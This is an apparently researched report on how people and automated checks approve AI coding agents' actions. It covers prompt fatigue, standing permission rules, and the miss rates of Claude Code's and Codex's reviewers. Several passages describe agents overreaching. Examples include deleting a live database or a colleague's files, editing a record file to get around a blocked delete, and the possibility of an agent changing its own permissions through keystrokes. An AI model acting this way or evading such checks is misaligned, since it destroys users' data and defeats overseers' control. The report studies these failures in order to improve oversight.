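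Busse and colleagues tested this with 1,236 people in a second experiment. Participants saw a series of messages and were supposed to open those signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some groups earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly opened, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they opened one from "Unknown". The researchers later offered everyone the full bonus. Compared with no money at stake, the smaller reward cut the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14.

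Of the 784 people in the paid groups who gave an answer, 681 said the money had made them read more carefully. At least some inattention is therefore a choice, though the money may also have worked partly by making the signature line more interesting and so holding their attention. But on one measure, the number of messages before a person's first costly mistake, people with the small reward did no better than those with none.

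The experiment also shows how easily the four causes get mixed up. People who had first answered 20 harmless dialogs made wrong choices 16 percentage points more often than people who had answered only one. This looks like habituation, but some of the extra mistakes may have come from rarity, because the researchers also made bad messages rarer for the group with 20. Bad messages made up only about three of that group's 41 test dialogs, compared with about half for the other group.

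An employer can't copy the incentive directly. If a company docked a developer's pay for each bad approval, she could protect herself by refusing everything, as 60 of Busse and colleagues' participants did before the researchers excluded them. The company would also be blaming her for a failure that the design had made likely. And the money's effect has been shown to last only for sessions averaging about six minutes. The better way to make reading worthwhile is to stop asking about actions that rarely matter, although this means missing the few that do.

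### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In a trial published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people stopped a dangerous request from a coding agent in conditions close to normal use. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

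The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including all but six of the 143 that the testers stopped.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point in a session. By the break-even rule, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, the 16.3-second prompt is worth its cost early in a session when the average harm exceeds about $1,600. After 50 prompts, the average harm must exceed about $5,400.

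Even if testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fading attention within a session therefore explains only a small part of why they approved them. Years of seeing other dialogs may have already habituated some testers. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

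The most serious objection to the trial is that participants had little to lose, because they were working on somebody else's project in an environment built for a study. Busse and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would have been more careful with something at stake, so developers may catch more than 13.6% when an agent asks to delete their own work. It is hard to guess how much more, because developers on real projects also have deadlines and may have learned to trust the agent.

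The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have pushed the result in either direction. People often take more care when they are being watched, but these testers thought they were in a coding study, so they may have tried to look good by finishing the coding quickly.

Showing each tester a single dangerous command made the trial realistic, since nobody could learn to expect more, but it gave Anthropic only one answer from each person. The result could mean that about one tester in seven is reliably careful, or that everybody is careful about one time in seven. Finding the careful people and giving them the important decisions could help a company only in the first case.

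Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the trial in an announcement where it defended replacing human approval with its own product, and it chose the commands, the kind of tester and the point of comparison. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was to someone reading quickly. The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the next day that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was unsafe, but he noted that the automated check had still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions.

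These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate of what overseers catch in general. With a conventional prompt, participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of harmful requests, though half the requests they saw were harmful. Still, the gap between people and the automated check in Anthropic's trial was about 75 percentage points. Somewhat more careful testers would have narrowed that gap, but to close it they would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands.

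### Why the fall doesn't reveal its cause

Any of the four causes, not just habituation, could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because several things change together as a session goes on. The tester has seen more prompts, which could lead to habituation, but she has also been working longer, which could make her less vigilant.

She has also gathered evidence that danger is rare. Suppose she starts with no idea how often requests are harmful and updates her estimate by a standard rule from probability theory. After n harmless prompts in a row, she should put the chance that the next one is harmful at

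1 ÷ (n + 2)

That is about 14% after five prompts and about 2% after 50. She might then miss the dangerous command because she no longer expects it, as people missed the rare tools. Or she might conclude that reading has become a waste of time and stop. The harmless prompts that lead to either response would also habituate her.

Another weakness of the comparison is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the switch. If it did so after a set amount of time, people who approve prompts quickly would have answered more of them by then, and the group with 50 or more prompts would have included more careless testers from the start. The catch rate would then fall with the number of prompts even if nobody became less careful. The late commands could also have been harder to recognise, but this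 is less likely because the automated check blocked them just as often.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and leave the rest of the session alone.

| What to change | Which explanation a higher catch rate would support |
|---|---|
| Give late prompts a new appearance | Habituation |
| Spread the same number of prompts over less time | Declining vigilance |
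| Include more dangerous commands, without announcing it | Rarity |
| Reward testers for each dangerous command they stop | A decision not to read |

None of these tests fully isolates one cause of fading attention. Adding more dangerous commands makes them less surprising, but also makes reading the prompts more worthwhile. A reward may make people look harder at prompts they had tuned out. Giving testers a break would be even less informative, because rest restores vigilance and, as Vance and colleagues found, also undoes some habituation.

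The tests would also need about 105 testers in each group, each facing one dangerous command, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 5% and 17%. Few teams could run a test that size on their own developers.

A team that can't tell which of these causes is making an overseer's attention fade can still send her fewer harmless requests, which should help with all of them. Suppose she gets 1,000 requests a week, five of them harmful, and the team finds a safe way to settle 900 of the harmless ones without asking her. She then sees a tenth as many prompts and spends less time on watch. The share of her prompts that are harmful rises from 0.5% to 5%, so harmful requests surprise her less and each prompt is more worth reading.

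## Replacing repeated requests with standing rules

An overseer who keeps giving the same answer to the same request could set a standing rule and stop seeing that prompt. If a developer always lets her agent run the tests, writing a rule that allows it takes a few seconds and saves her many interruptions. The drawback is that she has to decide before she knows the circumstances in which the agent will use the permission, whereas prompts let her judge each request as it comes up. Phone makers faced the same choice between rules and prompts, and researchers have measured how well their compromise works.

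### Asking once on a phone

Up to version 5.1, Android asked users to grant permissions when they installed an app. They had to accept the whole list before they had ever used the app, or do without it, and few people read or understood the list. Apple's iOS and later versions of Android ask the first time an app tries to use something sensitive, such as the phone's location, so the user knows what she was doing when the request appeared. Her answer is still a standing rule, because the phone applies it to every later request from that app for the same permission.

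Asking users to approve every request would be impractical. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), 36 people used modified Android phones for a week. Apps requested sensitive permissions, such as access to the phone's location or text messages, an average of 213 times an hour on each phone. Afterward, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Participants said they would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see running and 43% of requests from hidden ones.

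When the same person judged two requests from the same app for the same permission, the answers agreed only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was visible both times or hidden both times. Someone may want a map app to have her location while she is using it but not while it runs in the background, and a first-use rule applies the same answer to both cases.

First-use rules did better in a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), in which Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues followed 131 Android users for about a month. Once a day, participants reported on their phones whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The table shows how often each way of asking would have matched the median participant's answers.

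| When the phone asks | Everyone | People who nearly always gave one answer | People who varied their answers | Prompts during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 25.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 0 |
| At first use | 84.6% | 93.3% | 64.5% | 12.3 |
| At first use, separately for visible and hidden apps | 83.3% | 92.9% | 64.3% | 15.8 |

The installation figure is low because that policy allows every request, while participants wanted to refuse 60% of them. Refusing every request would have matched the median participant's wishes 75% of the time, so the first-use rule did only moderately better than a fixed answer. The first-use rule worked well for the 53% of participants who allowed or refused at least nine requests in ten. For the rest, an earlier answer didn't match what they wanted for a later request about a third of the time.

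Asking separately about visible and hidden apps didn't help this time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 result. The 2015 figures come from 36 people over a single week, so the later ones probably deserve more weight. A team can't assume that adding one condition will make a rule fit.

In both studies the answers had no effect on the apps, and people may refuse more freely when refusing doesn't break anything. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, therefore built phones that enforced refusals by giving apps false data, such as a recording of whale song instead of sound from the microphone. Their 37 participants refused only 24% of requests, but the first-use rule was still wrong 20% of the time for the median participant. In two thirds of the errors, an app received data that the participant wanted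 to withhold. Nearly a third of participants hadn't realised that their first answer would become a standing rule for later requests.

### Predicting the answer instead

Software could also learn from a person's past answers and predict the next one. The 2017 model by Wijesekera and colleagues combined other people's decisions with up to 12 of the user's own, and its predictions were 96.8% accurate. But ten of the 131 participants had some low-confidence predictions, and the model's median accuracy for those ten was about 60%. In the team's 2018 study, a version running on people's phones matched 90% of the median participant's answers, compared with 80% for the first-use rule.

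Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to say which data it could share with which tools. Their model predicted these choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. At 85.1% accuracy, an overseer with 200 requests a day would get about 30 wrong answers.

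These accuracy figures also measure how well predictions matched people's choices, and those choices may have been unwise. Wu and colleagues sometimes included data that the task didn't need. When participants mistook such data for necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a model that predicted their choices perfectly would have shared it too. The 2017 phone study assumed that nobody was trying to fool the model, which is a poor assumption for an agent that reads strangers' emails. A written rule can also be wrong, but the overseer can read it and see what it allows.

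### Letting people write rules for an agent

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether written rules give better protection. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day. It sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

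One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model screened the actions first. It allowed eight and referred the ten it flagged as doubtful to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group started by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

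| | Approving every action | Automated check | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The standing-rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated check, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the groups that blocked more overreach weren't refusing everything.

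The rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. They saved an estimated 12.9 seconds compared with approving every action, but the interval ran from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6. The rule writers spent about 98 seconds on average answering prompts, so writing four rules must have taken about 31 seconds. If they had reused the rules on a second, similar day, they would have saved about 45 seconds that day, or nearly a third of the time. Yan also expects the savings to grow with use.

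### Why the rules blocked so little

Most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants who wrote rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "ask" rules triggered prompts for 199 of these, and the participants approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

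Rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to approve or refuse every action and 46.1% in the group with the automated check. The popularity of "ask" doesn't explain why they approved so much. Selection explains part of the gap, because people who had written "never" rules didn't see the prompts they would have refused. But 60.4% of the overreach still went ahead when the count includes actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, so selection can't account for most of the gap.

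People who chose "ask" may have relaxed because they took each prompt as a sign that their safeguard was working. They may also have felt they had already done the careful part by writing the rules. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and their ratings of how much control they had didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups. Seeing fewer routine prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the group with the automated check saw about as few and approved much less overreach.

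Results from the group with the automated check also offer slight evidence that concentrating an overseer's attention on doubtful requests may not help. Seven of the ten prompts this group saw were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people asked to approve everything, yet the group blocked no more overreach. Making harmful requests more common should help people who have stopped expecting them, but the session may have been too short for many participants to reach that point.

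Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. When the assistant asked 109 people whether it should call the airport to confirm their flight, 98 agreed, and many probably thought it helpful. Excluding that action, the approval rates are about 32% for people who approved everything, 40% with the automated check and 61% with rules, so the gap remains. More worryingly, rule writers approved some actions they had earlier rejected. Before the task, everyone said what the assistant should do in eight imagined situations. Rule writers were later asked about 56 overreach actions that matched something they had said it should never do, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, such as a price of only $12.

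The categories were probably too broad for participants to give firm answers. A single rule about spending had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass she hadn't. In 66 cases, a participant gave different answers to the two imagined situations in a category, and in 53 of these the resulting rule was "ask". Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues, who judged whether to share specific data with a specific tool, chose "always share" or "never share" about 44% of the time. Only 19% of the rules in Yan's study were as firm, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

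Breadth can't be the only reason, because participants also hesitated to commit when they seemed sure. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "allow" to both situations in a category or "never" to both, but participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. Both of the private-information actions that day were overreach, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. They couldn't have known which actions would come up, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

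Firmer rules would have helped only partly. If those 23 people had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 53% of overreach, less than the people asked to approve each action. In the other three categories, the six "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. A "never" rule works well only when the overseer wants few of the actions in its category.

The study was short, taking participants about 11 minutes, and nobody risked real money or private data. The groups were small, and after the random assignment Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. In the original random sample, the gap between rules and approving everything was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of those people had written rules. The three arrangements also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing the rules made people more lenient.

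### Rules that allow nearly anything

Many developers make the opposite mistake and allow too much. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule allowing shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python or Node, which run programs. A rule that allows Python lets an agent write and run a script that deletes a folder or uploads a customer list, though the rule looks narrow because it names only one program.

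The 5% and the 43% appear to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one with almost no limits. If they are instead shares of the rule writers, about half did. Either way, the share with such rules was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Developers probably write them because the exact command changes slightly each time, so a narrower rule would keep failing to match and the prompts would continue.

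The figures count people, so they don't show how often agents used the rules or whether the agents ran in an isolated environment. While Anthropic's automated check is on, it ignores these very broad rules, but they apply again when the developer switches to another mode.

### Permissions that only grow

Narrow rules can also add up to broad access. Suppose a developer lets her agent read the project folder on Monday, download libraries on Wednesday and upload files to a test server on Friday. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they let the agent copy the whole project to the server. Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, and that products have no systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that gave the agent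 write access to live data during development work.

Removing a rule may not remove the agent's access. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system that lets a user limit access to one resource and period, such as her calendar for July. If two permissions overlap and she deletes one, the agent may still have access through the other, and she has to keep track of this herself. In Michael and Roesner's tests, one desktop agent offered no way to revoke permissions from old sessions. A list of rules is therefore less useful to an overseer than a list of what the agent can currently access.

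### How to write a standing rule

A good rule describes the outcome the overseer wants, such as "let the agent test the login module without changing anything else", rather than just naming a program, as "allow Python" does. Software then has to enforce the rule. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent deleted emails from her inbox anyway, because her instruction was only text for it to interpret.

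A rule against a consequence is harder to enforce than a rule against a named command. Yan built a program that used a language model to label software tools by consequence, based on their names and descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. So for serious consequences, an overseer should also remove the access the agent would need to cause them. Even a rule about running tests needs an isolated environment, because the agent may have rewritten the tests.

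A standing rule should cover only particular folders, recipients, amounts or data. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people arranging travel chose "always share" for 44% of requests involving their calendar but only 18% of those involving their cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for travel would not have fit both preferences. The rule should also end with the task or on a fixed date, and the screen should show when it ends, since many phone users misunderstood how long their answers lasted.

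The overseer can then try to think of a case in which she would want a different answer. If she can't, she should choose "allow" or "never". If she can, she should try narrowing the rule before settling for "ask". She can check a draft of the rule against last week's log to see which requests it would have settled and which would still have interrupted her. The rule should expire on its review date unless she renews it, so that access ends if she forgets about it.

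| Step | Example for the login module | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Name the consequence | Run the module's tests | Yan tested four broad categories as part of a whole design, which blocked less overreach than asking every time |
| Limit the scope | Only in an isolated copy of the project, with no network access | Phone studies compared broader and narrower rules, with mixed results; untested for agents |
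| Limit the duration | Until the agent finishes this task | Untested |
| Choose "allow" or "never" if the answer is known | Allow these tests; never send customer records outside the company | Yan recorded what such rules did, but didn't test encouraging people to choose them |
| Set a review date | Friday, when the rule expires unless renewed | Untested |

Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, software could offer a rule allowing messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The overseer would have to confirm the rule, which matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warned, repeated approval may not show what someone wants. The *AC4A* system uses a language model to turn a plain-language request into a formal permission, which the user can check and change before it takes effect. But someone tired of prompts may accept a draft that is too broad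 as readily as she would have approved the prompts.

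## Leaving routine cases to an automated check

A standing rule covers only the requests that somebody foresaw, but an automated check can evaluate an unforeseen request when it arrives, without asking the overseer. Other software took decisions away from users long before AI agents existed. Microsoft's Jon DeVaan noted in *Update on UAC* that by early 2009, Windows Live Mail blocked malicious attachments outright and Internet Explorer 8 had a filter that recognised malicious websites.

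### How Windows cut its own prompts

DeVaan was writing about User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista. It prompted users more often at first. Before a program could change the whole system, for example by turning off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and showed a dialog for the user to approve the change.

In October 2008, Microsoft's Ben Fathi published data on Windows Vista's prompts in *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt, and 775,312 different programs caused them. Users approved 89% of the prompts. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts.

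By August 2008, the number of programs causing prompts had fallen to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt to 33%. Part of the decline came from people installing less software as their computers aged. But people annoyed by the prompts had also complained, and software makers had rewritten many programs so that they no longer needed full control of the machine. Those changes improved security regardless of what people clicked when a prompt appeared.

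Windows 7 then dropped most of the prompts that Windows itself had caused. By default, it prompted users only when a program from outside Windows needed full control. According to Mark Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Windows components could skip the prompt if they carried the Windows signature, sat in a folder that ordinary users couldn't change and met a few further conditions. Microsoft excluded the command prompt from this exemption because it can run any script. A rule that allows an agent to run Python is dangerous for the same reason.

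Microsoft promised that Windows 7 would show 29% fewer User Account Control (UAC) prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. It had also compared two groups using a test version, one with the new UAC setting and one with Vista's. People found UAC irritating once they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in one session in 24 with the new setting and one in 6.7 with Vista's. Microsoft's DeVaan reported no meaningful difference between the groups in how many machines picked up malicious software.

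This is weak evidence that the missing prompts had been useless. DeVaan gave no infection counts, and infections may have been too rare in a test group to show a difference. He also argued that the disputed prompts concerned what malicious software could do once it was running, which a count of infected machines doesn't measure.

Critics objected that users would no longer be told about changes to Windows settings, including the UAC setting itself. The blogger Long Zheng showed that a script could turn the prompts off by sending keystrokes to the control panel. One person commenting on DeVaan's post didn't mind if his son's friend took a drink from the fridge, but wanted to know if the boy was removing the lock from a bedroom door. In *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, Microsoft agreed to ask for confirmation before any change to the UAC level. This left the objection that malicious software could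 insert its own code into a trusted Windows program and gain full control without a prompt.

An agent could try Zheng's trick too. Claude Code's automated check blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, because the agent could use them to change its own permissions.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, Anthropic has Claude Code take each action through a fixed order and stop at the first step that settles it.

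1. The program looks for a standing rule. "Never" rules block the action, "ask" rules produce a permission prompt and narrow "allow" rules let the action run.
2. If no rule applies, it allows actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder. A few protected files are exceptions, and the first attempt to read outside the folder produces a prompt.
3. Nearly everything else, such as shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.
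4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns which rule it broke. It then looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only actions that it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere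 from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and removed the results because they may contain hostile text. Without this information, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel job 4512, the classifier can't check whether a search showed that the job was the user's.

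In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic's current written rules are stricter. According to its *Auto mode config*, a user can lift many blocks by describing the exact action, such as "force-push this branch", but a general request to tidy up isn't enough. No request lifts a block on sending secrets outside the organisation.

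### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on the sandbox. The agent can act freely inside it and must request approval for anything beyond its limits. With Auto-review switched on, a separate agent answers most of those requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, so most actions never needed a decision from a person or the automated reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted people for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

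The reviewer's 99% approval rate is even higher than that of Claude Code users who answer their own prompts. This is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder, actions under narrow "allow" rules | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the check reads | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | The same conversation, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
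| Can it look things up? | The program supplies a few facts, such as whether work is unsaved | Yes, through read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| After a block | Safer route, or ask the user | Safer route, or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which also advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review. Vista's prompts led software makers to fix a similar problem. A silent check creates less pressure to fix it because users aren't interrupted.

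Claude Code and Codex have had different defaults. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Organisations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do unattended runs launched from scripts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. In May 2026, Codex still sent requests to the user unless someone selected the automated reviewer, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). OpenAI selects that reviewer in its internal setup, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

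### What a person adds to the check

In Anthropic's trial, paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
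| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check alone stopped 937 of 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. If a command had to get past both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. They caught far fewer, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the check to recognise, so a second reviewer added less than the separate catch rates suggest.

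Under the break-even rule, those six catches would be expensive. If a prompt costs 27 cents and one request in 1,000 is harmful, adding an overseer prompt for every request to the check pays only if a missed harmful request causes more than about $48,000 of harm on average. Without the check, the break-even point was about $2,000.

A rested overseer who saw only doubtful requests might add more to what the check catches, because she would have fewer prompts to answer and a larger share of them would be harmful. Suppose the check had passed her half of the 116 harmful requests it missed and still blocked everything it blocked before. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate with a conventional prompt was 45%. If she stopped that share of the 58 requests, she and the check together would stop about 91.5% of all harmful requests. With the experiment's most informative screen, they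 would stop about 93%.

This arrangement, which Anthropic's trial didn't test, depends on the check identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. The check had allowed the 116 commands it missed, so an overseer who sees only what it blocks can correct false alarms but can't catch misses like these.

By Anthropic's early figures, disagreement between the classifier's two stages separates harmful from harmless requests too poorly to be a useful sign of doubt. The second stage cleared about 8% of all harmless actions and 10% of overreach after the first had flagged them. If the overseer saw only these cases, and one action in 1,000 was overreach, it would make up about one in 780 of the requests that reached her. She would have far fewer prompts, but harmful ones would be almost as rare among them as before.

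In Yan's experiment, screening out routine requests didn't help people block more overreach. This result is also discouraging, though the benefit of reviewing fewer requests might take days to appear.

### Serious harm in real sessions

The trial used staged commands, so Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. All had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as a 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

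These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report how often it flagged sessions of each kind. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have the higher rate per 10,000 sessions. The two rates would be equal if auto-mode sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged.

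Users had also chosen their own mode. Auto mode was still an opt-in research preview, and Anthropic advised people to review changes to important infrastructure themselves, so developers who followed the advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval. "Manual" sessions may also have included actions that no person reviewed, since about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules allowing shell commands. But auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong, so the comparison could understate the check's advantage.

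The result is consistent with the trial and comes from real work, but it doesn't show that switching a given developer to auto mode would more than halve her risk.

### Ambiguous tasks

Independent researchers got a much worse result when they tested incomplete requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but didn't fully specify which objects the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable. An answer key hidden from the check listed the permitted targets.

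A test of the research preview of Claude Code's auto mode, published on 4 April 2026, eleven days after the preview's release, examined 253 actions that changed something. Of the actions that overreached, 81.0% went ahead (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which never reached auto mode's classifier. When the usual command for deleting files was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded what existed, with the same effect. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that overreached and blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.

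Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the check fails in ordinary work. The unseen file edits are a more general weakness. The current version of auto mode still allows most edits in the project folder without consulting the classifier, because, according to Anthropic, developers can review and reverse them through the project's saved history. Reversing an edit restores source code, but it doesn't restore what another system deleted because of that edit.

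In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks with newer products. The check in Claude Code 2.1.311 approved 13 of 24 overreach actions, or 54%. Codex 0.164.0 approved 93%, and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, approved 80%. None of the checks blocked overreach significantly more often than they blocked permitted actions. With only 24 actions, Claude Code's true approval rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the 54% is not clear evidence of progress since April.

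These percentages leave out the tasks in which an agent proposed nothing wrong. Of the 128 tasks, 13 ended with unauthorised changes in Claude Code, 24 in Qwen Code and 54 in Codex.

When Yang and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that in 132 of the 143 overreach actions, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in its tools' output. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only her own files, but her request didn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion.

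The researchers added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and part of the project, then ran the checks on the same actions again.

| Agent | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
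| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier figures because the checks don't always give the same answer for the same action. On three occasions, Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, so the checks were not just becoming more cautious. It also changed what the agents tried to do. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none proposed any overreach in 384 runs.

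Neither more powerful models nor more information made up for a request that didn't state its limits. With the original requests, the miss rate stayed at about 60% across a range of models, even when they saw the tool results. When the request stated the limits, showing the tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%, because the check could then compare a job's owner with the permitted owner. Claude Code's decision to hide tool results from its classifier therefore makes misses more likely, especially when a command identifies a job only by number.

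Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the harm would be small or easy to undo. The break-even rule might support that reasoning for an unstated limit, but a user who states a limit expects the agent to keep to it.

### Whether only people can supply intent

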